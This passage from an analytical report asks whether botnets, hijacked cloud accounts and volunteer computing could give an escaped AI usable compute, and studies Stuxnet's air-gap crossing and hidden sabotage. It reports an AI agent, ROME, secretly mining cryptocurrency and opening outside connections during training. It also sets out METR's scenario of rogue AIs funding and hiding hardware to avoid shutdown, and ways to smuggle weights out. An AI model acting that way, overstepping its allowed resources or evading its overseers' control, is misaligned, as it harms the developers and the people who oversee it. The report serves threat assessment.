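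For Conficker in 2009, the calculation starts with 6 million infected computers, near the lower end of the Rendon Group's range. If 27 percent of them were online, as with Torpig, *N* is about 1.6 million. For *s*, it uses the 5.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s of Gutmann's Pentium 4, which is reasonable for a worm that mostly infected older versions of Windows. There is no measurement of *u*, so the calculation assumes a half. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2009 was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with a measured 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on the TOP500 list.

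For 2026, the calculation assumes 2 million home devices, the reported minimum for the Popa botnet, all of them always on. A cheap television box typically has four small processor cores at about 1.5 GHz, each able to do eight operations per cycle, so *s* is about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The data centre in the comparison is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists it as having 200,000 AI chips. The calculation treats each chip as an Nvidia H100, which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and assumes that large AI jobs achieve 40 percent of that.

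| System | Machines or chips online | Speed of each (FLOP/s) | Usable share | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, all versions, 2009 | 1.6 million | 5.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 50% | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Conficker, version C only, December 2009 | 95,000 | 5.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 50% | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Jaguar, 2009 | – | – | – | 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> (measured) |
| Botnet of home devices, 2026 | 2 million | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 50% | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
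| Colossus, 2025 | 200,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 40% | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The 2009 figures are for calculations with 64-bit numbers. The 2025 and 2026 figures are for calculations with the less precise numbers that AI programs use, so only systems from the same period can be compared.

In theory, all the machines infected with Conficker had two and a half times the combined speed of the Jaguar supercomputer. They would still have been faster than Jaguar if the operators could use only about a fifth of each machine's computing power. But by December the operators could reach only the machines infected with version C. Those machines, which were behind 300,000 to 400,000 IP addresses, had a combined speed of about a seventh of Jaguar's.

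Rodney Joffe of Neustar made a similar comparison in a 2010 talk on cloud computing for criminals. He put Conficker at 6.4 million computers with 18 million processors, and Google at 500,000 computers with 1.5 million processors (*What is LINPACK rating of Conficker* (2010)). The Conficker figures include machines that the worm's operators could no longer reach. They also imply nearly three processors per infected computer, which seems high for home computers of the time.

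The gap is much wider in 2026. Colossus has about 1,600 times the computing power of the botnet, which is roughly equivalent to 125 Colossus chips. Renting that much computing power would cost about $2.2 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip.

A botnet's computing power depends much more on the kind of machine than on the number of machines. A gaming computer with a top graphics card can do about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s on AI work, as much as 2,000 television boxes. A botnet of 100,000 such computers, again with half their speed available, would reach a sixteenth of Colossus's total. Nobody has reported a botnet like this, and its victims would be unusually likely to notice it because it would slow down their games.

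### What criminals earned from computing

Some criminals have used captured machines for calculation, and their income gives a rough idea of what the computing was worth. Most of them mined cryptocurrency. In Bitcoin, for example, computers compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the winner receives new coins. Few tasks suit a botnet better than mining, because each guess is independent of the others and the machines hardly need to communicate.

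In *Botcoin* (2014), Huang and colleagues extracted botnet operators' account details from mining malware and followed the payments through Bitcoin's public record of transactions. The botnets they could trace had earned at least 4,500 bitcoins, worth $45,000 at a typical 2012 price of $10 each, or $450,000 at the $100 that bitcoins reached in the spring of 2013. Both sums are much smaller than the $72 million that the ring behind Conficker's fake antivirus program took, although that ring also reached victims by means other than Conficker.

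In 2013, Symantec examined ZeroAccess, a botnet of about 1.9 million computers that had been used for bitcoin mining and for false clicks on advertisements. It ran the mining program on an old computer in its laboratory and found that a year of mining would produce about 41 cents' worth of bitcoins. If the whole botnet had mined for a full day, it would have earned the operators about $2,165 and used around $561,000 worth of electricity, so mining was worthwhile only because the computers' owners paid for the electricity.

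Mining Bitcoin on ordinary computers became impractical once companies began selling chips built only to mine it. Criminals moved to Monero, a currency designed so that general-purpose processors could still compete. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil estimated in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) that malware had mined more than 4 percent of all the Monero in circulation, worth tens of millions of dollars.

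This record suggests that raw computing power is one of the less valuable things a botnet can offer. Operators have usually preferred to sell what a rented server cannot easily supply, such as a victim's passwords or a home internet address. Criminals value a processor by the money it brings in, but the computing power could be worth more to an AI that had nowhere else to run. An AI with any other source of income, though, could probably rent better hardware with less trouble.

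### AI chips in data centres

Botnets could rival supercomputers in the 2000s because both used similar processors. The supercomputer Jaguar used server versions of the chips in desktop computers and had about 224,000 cores. The computers infected by a large worm had several million cores in total.

AI work has since moved to specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are rarely found in homes. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. The Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts of electricity, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. Companies' share of the computing power in the study's data rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent by 2025, and about three-quarters of the total was in the United States.

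In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the main designers had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The 2 million home devices from the comparison above, running at full speed, would equal 100 H100s, or one part in 150,000 of that total. A worm that took over every television box in the world would still miss most of the hardware that matters for AI.

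Because AI chips are concentrated in large clusters, an attacker with one stolen administrator's password can gain more useful computing power than a botnet of millions of home devices provides. This concentration also helps defenders, since a few companies run most of these chips, charge for their use by the hour and employ people to monitor them.

### Stolen cloud and GPU capacity

The nearest modern equivalent of the botnet that AI-risk writers imagined is a hijacked cloud account or cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). Thieves have hijacked both, mostly to mine cryptocurrency.

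In January 2024 Europol announced the arrest in Ukraine of a man suspected of using hacked cloud accounts to create more than a million virtual computers and mine about $2 million in cryptocurrency. Charles Parks, an American, opened his own accounts under false company names instead of hacking existing ones, according to prosecutors. They said he obtained computing priced at $3.5 million from two cloud providers without paying, and used it to mine coins worth about $970,000. He pleaded guilty in December 2024.

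Other attackers targeted AI hardware directly. The program Ray divides AI work among the machines in a cluster, and by default it accepts instructions from anyone who can reach it. Its makers expect customers to keep it on a private network, but thousands did not. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters for seven months. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which captured clusters searched for others and infected them, much as a worm does. The attackers limited their cryptocurrency mining to about 60 percent of a machine's capacity so that the owners would be slower to notice.

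Thieves can also steal the use of an AI model without touching its hardware. The security company Sysdig reported in May 2024 that criminals were using stolen passwords to run large language models through other people's cloud accounts, which could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The thieves get answers from the model without getting a copy of it, and they lose access when the account's owner changes the password.

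Researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported at the end of 2025 that an AI agent called ROME had used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during its training and had opened a connection to an outside server, without being instructed to do either. The agent misused machines its developers had already given it and gained no new ones. The company's ordinary security alerts exposed the activity.

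### METR's estimate of what a rogue AI could gather

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered how much hardware an AI could collect after escaping its developers' control. In METR's analysis, the AI would get hardware mainly by paying for it, and botnets played little part. METR calculated that such AIs would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they won 5 percent of the market for fraudulent business emails.

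Rogue AIs that had obtained money would then have to spend it without a legal identity. METR thought they could get past basic customer checks through shell companies, or buy gaming graphics cards in shops. It estimated that such cards made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for running AI models. To avoid a shutdown, the AIs could spread their hardware over many small clusters. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that competent AIs could probably hide most of these clusters, and it found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs.

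At $2 an hour for each chip, $200 million a year would rent about 11,000 H100s, with about 90 times the computing power of the 2026 botnet in the comparison above but only about a twentieth of Colossus's. The estimate depends on the AIs succeeding at large-scale fraud while the police and other criminals work against them, which is much less certain than the price of a chip.

Tests soon afterwards supported part of METR's account. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tasks that an AI would need to complete to copy itself. The best models could already rent and set up computers from a cloud provider, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. Models have become far more capable since. METR's 10 percent figure for gaming cards is probably too high now, because data centres have been buying AI chips so quickly. A rogue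 AI would then depend more on hardware that large companies own.

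## Whether scattered machines can run or train an AI

The totals for Conficker and later botnets add up the speeds of separate machines. One program can use the whole total only if its work divides into pieces that the machines can do without waiting for each other. Four things limit how much of the total an AI could use:

- **Memory.** A machine can work on a model only if it can hold the weights, or at least its share of them. A television box with 2 gigabytes of memory adds nothing to a job that needs 20 gigabytes per machine.
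- **Bandwidth.** Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second, or 0.0075 gigabytes, the figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).
- **Delay.** A message between chips in a data centre takes a few microseconds. Between homes it takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, around ten thousand times longer, and buying a faster line does little to shorten it.
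- **Dropouts.** Owners switch their computers off. If other machines need the missing one's results, they all have to wait.

### Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody can divide limits the benefit of extra processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel, *n* processors speed up the job by this factor:

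speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one computer 100 hours, and 95 of those hours of work can be divided among many computers. A thousand computers finish the divisible part in about six minutes, but the other five hours remain, so the whole job takes about 5.1 hours, which is 19.6 times faster. A million computers would make it almost 20 times faster, and no number of computers could exceed that limit.

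John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and that extra data tends to enlarge only the work that can be divided among processors. Suppose the thousand computers get a job with 95,000 hours of divisible work and the same five hours of indivisible work. They finish in 100 hours, while one computer would need 95,005, so the speedup is now about 950.

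Sotala applied both laws to AI in 2012. He concluded that more processors could let a digital mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more factors in each decision, but might not make it think faster.

Neither formula includes the time machines spend communicating. Over slow connections, this time can grow with every machine added, until adding another makes the job take longer.

### The 2012 argument about synchronization

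The same issue came up on an internet forum in 2012, after someone described an AI that spread to home gaming computers through video games. A critic objected that splitting up a computation is difficult, because the machines can easily spend more time synchronizing than working, and bandwidth and delay soon limit their speed. The critic wrote that this is why companies like Google spend so much on custom data centres.

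The scenario's author agreed that this limited a single mind, but answered that the AI would be many minds exchanging messages. Human organisations already work this way, although speech carries a few kilobits a second at most and the internet carries far more. The critic objected that even if people could communicate at 50 megabytes a second, their organisations would not become 400,000 times more effective.

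The author's answer works only if a complete mind fits on one machine, which the author assumed it would. The author guessed that human-level AI could run on 10 to 100 of the best graphics cards of 2012, or on roughly one card from about 2020. The critic offered to bet against this. In 2026 a card from 2020 can run useful language models, but the strongest models need far more memory than it has. The author also considered botnets "computational chump change" and expected the AI to move into its own data centres quickly.

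### Three uses of many machines

An AI could use captured machines to run many independent copies of itself, run one large model split across the machines, or train a new model. These uses place very different demands on the machines and the network.

Covenant-72B, an open-weight model from March 2026, has 72 billion weights in 80 layers (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer passes 8,192 numbers to the next. The weights take up 144 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces this to 36 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

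If each machine runs its own copy of the model, it has to hold all 36 gigabytes of weights, which is too much for a gaming card with 24 or 32 gigabytes. A computer with 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory could hold them, but it would have to read them all again for every token, which takes 0.6 seconds at 60 gigabytes a second. Once the weights have arrived, only text has to cross the network, at a few bytes per token. If one machine drops out, the other copies keep running.

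Ten machines could split an 80-layer model by holding eight layers each, or 3.6 gigabytes per machine. For every token, each machine sends 16 kilobytes to the next, which takes about 2 milliseconds on a 60-megabit line. Network latency matters much more than bandwidth. At 50 milliseconds per transfer, one trip around the ten machines takes more than half a second, and the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Splitting the model across more machines makes every reply slower. With 80 machines holding one layer each, the trip would take over four seconds.

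A chain can work on several conversations at once, because the first machine can start on a new conversation while later machines are still processing the previous one. Its total output can therefore be high even if each reply is slow. But the chain stops if any machine drops out. If each machine has a 1 percent chance of dropping out in a given hour, a chain of ten has about a 10 percent chance of breaking in that hour, and a chain of 80 has about a 55 percent chance.

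Training a new model also requires storing an adjustment for every weight and running averages of past adjustments. A common method needs 16 bytes per weight, or more than 1.1 terabytes for this model. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and combine their adjustments after every step. At 32 bits per weight, each step would require sending 288 gigabytes, which would take more than ten hours over a home connection.

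| Use | What each machine must hold | What must cross the network |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 36 gigabytes | A few bytes per token |
| One model split between ten machines | 3.6 gigabytes | 16 kilobytes per token at each transfer |
| Ordinary training | 1.1 terabytes, or a share of it | 288 gigabytes per step |

### What volunteer computing was good at

Volunteers have lent spare computing time to science since the 1990s. SETI@home sent them separate pieces of radio telescope recordings to search for signals from other civilisations. Folding@home sent out simulations of how proteins move. In both projects a computer received a small package of work, calculated for hours without contacting any other volunteer's computer, and returned a short result. If it never replied, the server sent the package to another computer.

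At its peak in 2020, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about 2,400 times the figure Sotala had used. It was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at this speed would provide about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4.

This comparison shows how much hardware volunteers owned, but not that they could have trained GPT-4 with it. Folding@home could use nearly all of its machines because each could work without the others' results. An AI could divide some of its own work, such as guessing passwords or trying many separate solutions to a problem, in the same way if the program for each piece fitted on a home computer.

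### Running one model on volunteers' machines

BigScience's *Petals* runs language models split across volunteers' computers. Each volunteer loads some of a model's layers onto a consumer graphics card, and others in the network hold the rest. The project reports speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and up to 4 for Falcon (180 billion).

Six tokens a second is fast enough for a chat, but an AI agent that wrote 100,000 tokens while working through a hard problem would need more than four and a half hours. At that speed, the chain of machines has about 170 milliseconds per token, which leaves time for only a few transfers between distant homes. The best speeds therefore require volunteers whose machines can each hold many layers.

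Software for this has since become easier to use. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, describes a program of that name that combines whatever GPUs its users own. McKelvey was writing on behalf of the company whose networking software the program uses. Mesh LLM automatically runs a model on the user's own machine, sends the request to another machine, or splits the model across several.

### Training over the internet

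Training is much harder to spread out because the chips normally update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, over 60-megabit connections with the usual method would take about eight days per update and about 5,000 years in total.

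In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs far less communication between groups of chips. Each group trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The groups then combine the changes to their weights and continue from the result. They can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic between them by a factor of up to 500.

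Later methods reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes, or by rounding each one to a few bits. Each group saves what it leaves out and adds it to a later update.

DiLoCo still requires every group of machines to hold the whole model. The alternative is to split the model between machines, as Petals does, and compress the numbers that pass between layers. This approach suits wider models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent but quadruples the calculation. The machines then spend a smaller share of their time waiting on a slow connection.

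The largest training runs over the internet have used both approaches. The table's operation totals are estimates based on six operations per weight per token, except the total for Pluralis-8B, which was measured. The table includes Marin, an open project that trains its model centrally, for comparison.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Hardware | How it saved communication | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
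| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | Exchange every 100 steps, 8-bit changes | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | Larger changes first | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 groups of at least eight B200s | Exchange every 30 steps, changes compressed 146 times | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
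| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, plus 44 of the organiser's | Layer outputs compressed 100 times, 5% of weights averaged at a time | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | Layer outputs compressed 64 times | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Marin, 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 18 trillion planned | Central cluster | – | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

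Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a large model trained this way can perform well. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, three years before Covenant-72B. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing among four answers, even though Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the largest distributed pre-training run up to then.

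Covenant's groups trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time training. They also report that each group's downloads were limited to 500 megabits a second, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a group's eight chips.

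Orion-100B used the largest model but did very little training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day test that his company, Macrocosmos, stopped because of the cost. Macrocosmos split the model over 16 GPUs, with three copies of each part, and the model trained about 65 percent as fast as it would have on machines in one place. It processed about 9,000 tokens a second, so a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years.

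Marin's planned run is about five times as large as Covenant-72B's. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected it to take about three months. The largest commercial runs are much larger than either. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's run was in the same range as those internet runs.

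Training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. If both trends continued, it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up before 2030, mainly because of a shortage of hardware, though it thinks the methods could work at that scale.

Adding more groups to DiLoCo also makes training less efficient. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extends that trend to 10,000 groups and estimates that they would need six times as many operations as a central cluster to produce an equally good model.

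Google and other large companies have a different reason to train across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs across a company's own data centres from runs by volunteers over the internet. The company sites have dedicated cables and thousands of identical chips, so their success would be little evidence that home computers could do the same. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a plan for about a dozen such sites that together use 10 gigawatts.

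### Machines that come and go

Conventional training copes badly when machines drop out, even in a data centre. Every chip waits for the others after each step, so one failure can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty chips or memory.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) simulated training on 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 13 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work only 18 percent of the time, or 40 percent if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for each other raised this to 86 percent. About 6,600 home computers that each went offline once a day would also cause an interruption every 13 seconds.

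Pluralis-8B is the best real test of training an AI on unreliable machines. The company Pluralis split the model into seven stages and put each stage on several machines. Small coordinating programs sent each batch of text through one machine per stage and switched to another machine with the same stage if one disappeared. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run still got 63 percent as much training out of each unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s.

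### What would carry over to captured home devices

Everyone in these runs had chosen to take part, and most had hardware that few homes have. Cruz estimates that renting the eight B200s Covenant required costs about $50 an hour. Orion's 48 GPUs were in five American data centres.

Pluralis came closer to home conditions, but its contributors still needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits a second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Their median download speed was 703 megabits a second. Exchanges of weights failed more often in tests at 50 and 100 megabits a second. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept four of its machines in each of the other stages.

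The methods would work just as well on stolen hardware. An AI could use the same compression and ways of replacing missing machines. It would also need Covenant's checks on whether each update improves the model, because defenders who controlled some of the bots could send false updates.

Other parts of these systems would be harder to copy. Pluralis relied on a central server to admit machines and assign them to stages, and defenders could seize a server like that. Its machines also had to accept connections from each other, which most home routers block. A botnet could pass the traffic through other servers, but this would add delay.

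Training would be difficult to hide as well. Pluralis estimated that a contributor might need to send and receive at least 113 megabits a second at the busiest times. A full day at that rate would total about 1.2 terabytes, which could quickly use up a home's data allowance.

Running a split model needs much less traffic, and many captured computers could hold a few layers of Covenant-72B. Television boxes are poorly suited to this because they are slow. If each box held three layers, the model would need 27 boxes. At half the speed assumed in the comparison with Colossus, calculation and delay would take about seven seconds per token, so a 500-word answer would take well over an hour. Two million boxes could in theory produce about 350,000 tokens a second in total, but no single line of reasoning would go faster.

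The botnet precedent would apply best to independent copies of an AI, since they need no fast connection and can survive the loss of other machines. Such copies could also help with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which copies of a model attempt many problems and a program scores the results, so most of the computing goes into running the model. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 volunteer machines for this part of training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Separate machines adjusted the weights, using about a quarter as much computing power as the volunteers.

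A captured gaming computer with a 24-gigabyte card could hold a model of about that size at 4 bits per weight. What a botnet of such computers could do would depend mainly on how capable a model of that size can be.

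## Stuxnet: what the sabotage took and what it showed

Stuxnet's makers used the roughly 100,000 computers it infected as routes to the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control systems had no internet connection. They did not use the machines' computing power, so the case is relevant to two other abilities that worried AI-risk writers, namely crossing an air gap and damaging machinery without the operators realising why.

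Most of the technical detail comes from two studies. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, revised in February 2011, analyzes the Windows program and traces how it spread. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, connects the code to the design of the plant.

### Natanz and its fragile centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the slightly lighter atoms, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, from the heavier ones. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers at Natanz linked them in groups of 164, called cascades. Each cascade had 15 stages, and the gas became more enriched with each stage towards one end.

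Iran's centrifuge model, the IR-1, was an outdated European design that broke often. Officials cited in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) said failure rates could reach 10 percent a year. Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by adding a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours so the rest of the cascade could keep running. If this raised the gas pressure in a stage too much, another valve released some of the gas.

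Siemens controllers operated the valves and motors. The controllers are small computers, without screens or keyboards, that read sensors and send commands to equipment. Engineers program them from a Windows computer using Siemens software called Step 7, so anyone who controls that computer can change what the controllers do. Langner points out that Stuxnet needed no zero-days in the controllers because it misused features that Siemens had deliberately built in. Such features stay in use for years, whereas a software company can fix a bug quickly.

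### Crossing the air gap

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the oldest known version of Stuxnet spread only inside Step 7 project files. So someone had to bring an infected file or laptop to the plant. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch mole secretly installed this version on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

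By June 2009 the makers had a version that could spread by itself. Langner suggests they may have made this change because they could no longer infect the plant's authorised staff directly, or because a different contractor was responsible for the motors they now wanted to attack.

The new version could copy itself to USB drives and to other computers on the same local network. By 2010 it was using four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Two gave it full control of a computer, and two helped it spread. A criminal program had already used one of the spreading flaws in November 2008, and a security magazine had described the other in April 2009. Stuxnet also used an older flaw, the one Conficker had exploited, on computers whose owners had never installed the fix.

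Symantec could trace the spread because every copy of Stuxnet stored a record of the computers it had passed through. The makers first targeted five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, and infected them a total of ten times between June 2009 and May 2010. In one case, the first infection came only 12 hours after the makers finished that version. Symantec traced about 12,000 later infections back to those ten.

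People then carried the program the rest of the way. Contractors routinely connect their own laptops and USB sticks to a plant's control systems, and their computers are usually much easier to infect than the plant's. Langner thinks this is how the later version entered Natanz. Albright and colleagues suggest that the plant's own staff may have brought it in from infected personal computers. Either group could have done this unknowingly.

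Stuxnet's makers could not send orders to copies deep inside the plant, where the computers had no internet connection, so they put the entire attack into the program in advance. Copies on the same local network updated each other to the newest version, and copies on internet-connected computers reported to the makers' command servers.

Stuxnet also offers some evidence on how a confined AI might get out, since the contractors who carried the worm into Natanz probably also carried it out to their other clients. A small worm fits easily on a USB stick, but copying 500 gigabytes of model weights to a portable drive at 100 megabytes a second would take nearly an hour and a half. Someone would then have to connect the drive to a computer powerful enough to run the model. The AI would have to either get a person to do this knowingly or smuggle out a smaller program first.

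### Looking for one plant

Stuxnet did damage only where it found a particular set of equipment. It checked whether a computer had Step 7 and whether the attached controller was the right Siemens model. It then looked for at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Iran.

If the equipment matched, Stuxnet monitored the motors until it had counted enough readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz (turns per second), which took about 13 days at the expected rate. Albright and colleagues found that the code also contained the figure 1,064 hertz, which an official had given them in 2008 as the IR-1's normal speed. They could not confirm that Natanz used either company's converters. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Natanz, did not know which converters the plant had.

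These checks let Stuxnet spread widely without sabotaging every factory that used Siemens controllers. They also meant that a change of equipment at Natanz could have stopped the attack.

### Two ways to break a rotor

The 2007 version attacked by raising the gas pressure. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then played them in a loop, so the operators' screens and alarms kept receiving normal values. Meanwhile, it closed valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas could still flow in but could not get out, so the pressure rose. Langner believes the program also changed the settings of the pressure sensors so that the safety valves would stay shut.

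The program stopped before the pressure became high enough to turn the gas solid. Solidifying gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and engineers examining them would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that its makers wanted to put extra stress on the rotors so that they would break after a shorter working life.

The 2009 version attacked by changing the speed of the centrifuge motors. After 13 days of monitoring, it ordered the motors to run at 1,410 hertz, about a third faster than normal, and restored normal operation after 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it ordered them down to 2 hertz and back up to 1,064, which took 50 minutes. It then kept alternating between the two attacks, waiting about 27 days before each.

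At 1,410 hertz the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 metres a second, and its aluminium tube can withstand at most 440 to 450. Slowing down is also dangerous, because the rotor passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly. Albright and colleagues were unsure how much the rotor speeds changed. The motors might not have reached 1,410 hertz in the 15-minute attack, and they might have slowed by less than 200 hertz in the longer one.

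Langner, who helped to discover the recorded readings that Stuxnet played to operators, says that only the pressure attack used them, though many accounts describe them playing while the centrifuges spun out of control. The speed attack paused the controller's normal program, so any screen that took its readings from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed. This would have looked right because the speed was supposed to be constant. But this disguise was much cruder than the recordings. An engineer running diagnostics would eventually have noticed that the normal program had stopped, and staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

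### Discovery and damage

A small Belarusian security company, VirusBlokAda, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, a year after the self-spreading version began circulating and nearly three years after the mole's installation. Someone had uploaded a copy of the oldest version to VirusTotal, a public site that checks files for malware, in 2007, but security companies took six years to recognise it.

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. The count includes only computers that could contact the command servers, and it omits new infections in Iran after late August, when the country appears to have blocked connections to those servers.

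The damage at Natanz is less certain. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed. At the usual failure rate of up to 10 percent a year, about 220 would have broken in three months. The IAEA recorded that 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant were disconnected at the time.

Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges. President Ahmadinejad said that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Langner says that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the program infected.

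Estimates of the delay also vary. Langner puts it at two years, and Barrat at a couple of years. But the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges broke, and stayed at the higher level for months. Output was still far below what the machines were designed to produce, so Stuxnet may have prevented a larger increase.

A rough calculation of the direct loss gives a delay much shorter than two years. Suppose the plant lost the use of 1,000 centrifuges for eight months while about 4,000 others were running. It would have lost 8,000 centrifuge-months of work, or about two months' output from the other 4,000. Most of a two-year delay would have to come from indirect effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for faults and any postponed expansion.

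A more violent attack might not have delayed Iran longer. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges, more than it was operating, and Langner thinks that destroying every working machine at once would also have delayed it by no more than two years.

### What it took besides code

Symantec estimated that writing the program took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. A large criminal group could have afforded those 2.5 to 5 person-years of work, but the rest of the operation was much harder to copy.

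Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, including the layout of the cascades, the settings of the pressure controllers and the makes of equipment. They also needed somewhere to test the attack, which Langner argues must have been a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges containing real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave completely differently when their speed or pressure changes. Zero Day reports that a test in the United States in early 2006 showed that the sabotage could work, and that President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results.

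Stuxnet's makers signed part of the program with digital certificates belonging to two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that it would look legitimate to Windows. The companies' offices were close together, so Symantec suspected that someone had entered both buildings to steal the secret signing keys, but a hacker might have stolen them remotely.

The operation also took years. The makers registered domains for their command servers in November 2005, almost two years before the mole installed the program and four and a half years before its discovery. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged Stuxnet, so no official cost figure exists. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

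Researchers learned in 2026 that Stuxnet was probably part of a wider campaign. In April the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, a sabotage program whose makers completed a version on 30 August 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that it targeted two commercial programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and in most versions only once the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the pressure of an implosion bomb. It then lowered the pressures in the results, so a working design might seem to fail.

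Albright told Zero Day that Iran's weapons programme was the likely target. Nobody has identified Fast16's makers or measured its effect. Like Stuxnet, Fast16 required expert knowledge of a physical process and good intelligence. Its makers wrote code for up to ten versions of the simulation programs and apparently kept up as the engineers switched between versions. But they could have tested Fast16 on ordinary computers with copies of commercial software. They also took more care than Stuxnet's makers to contain it, and it would copy itself only to other machines on the local network.

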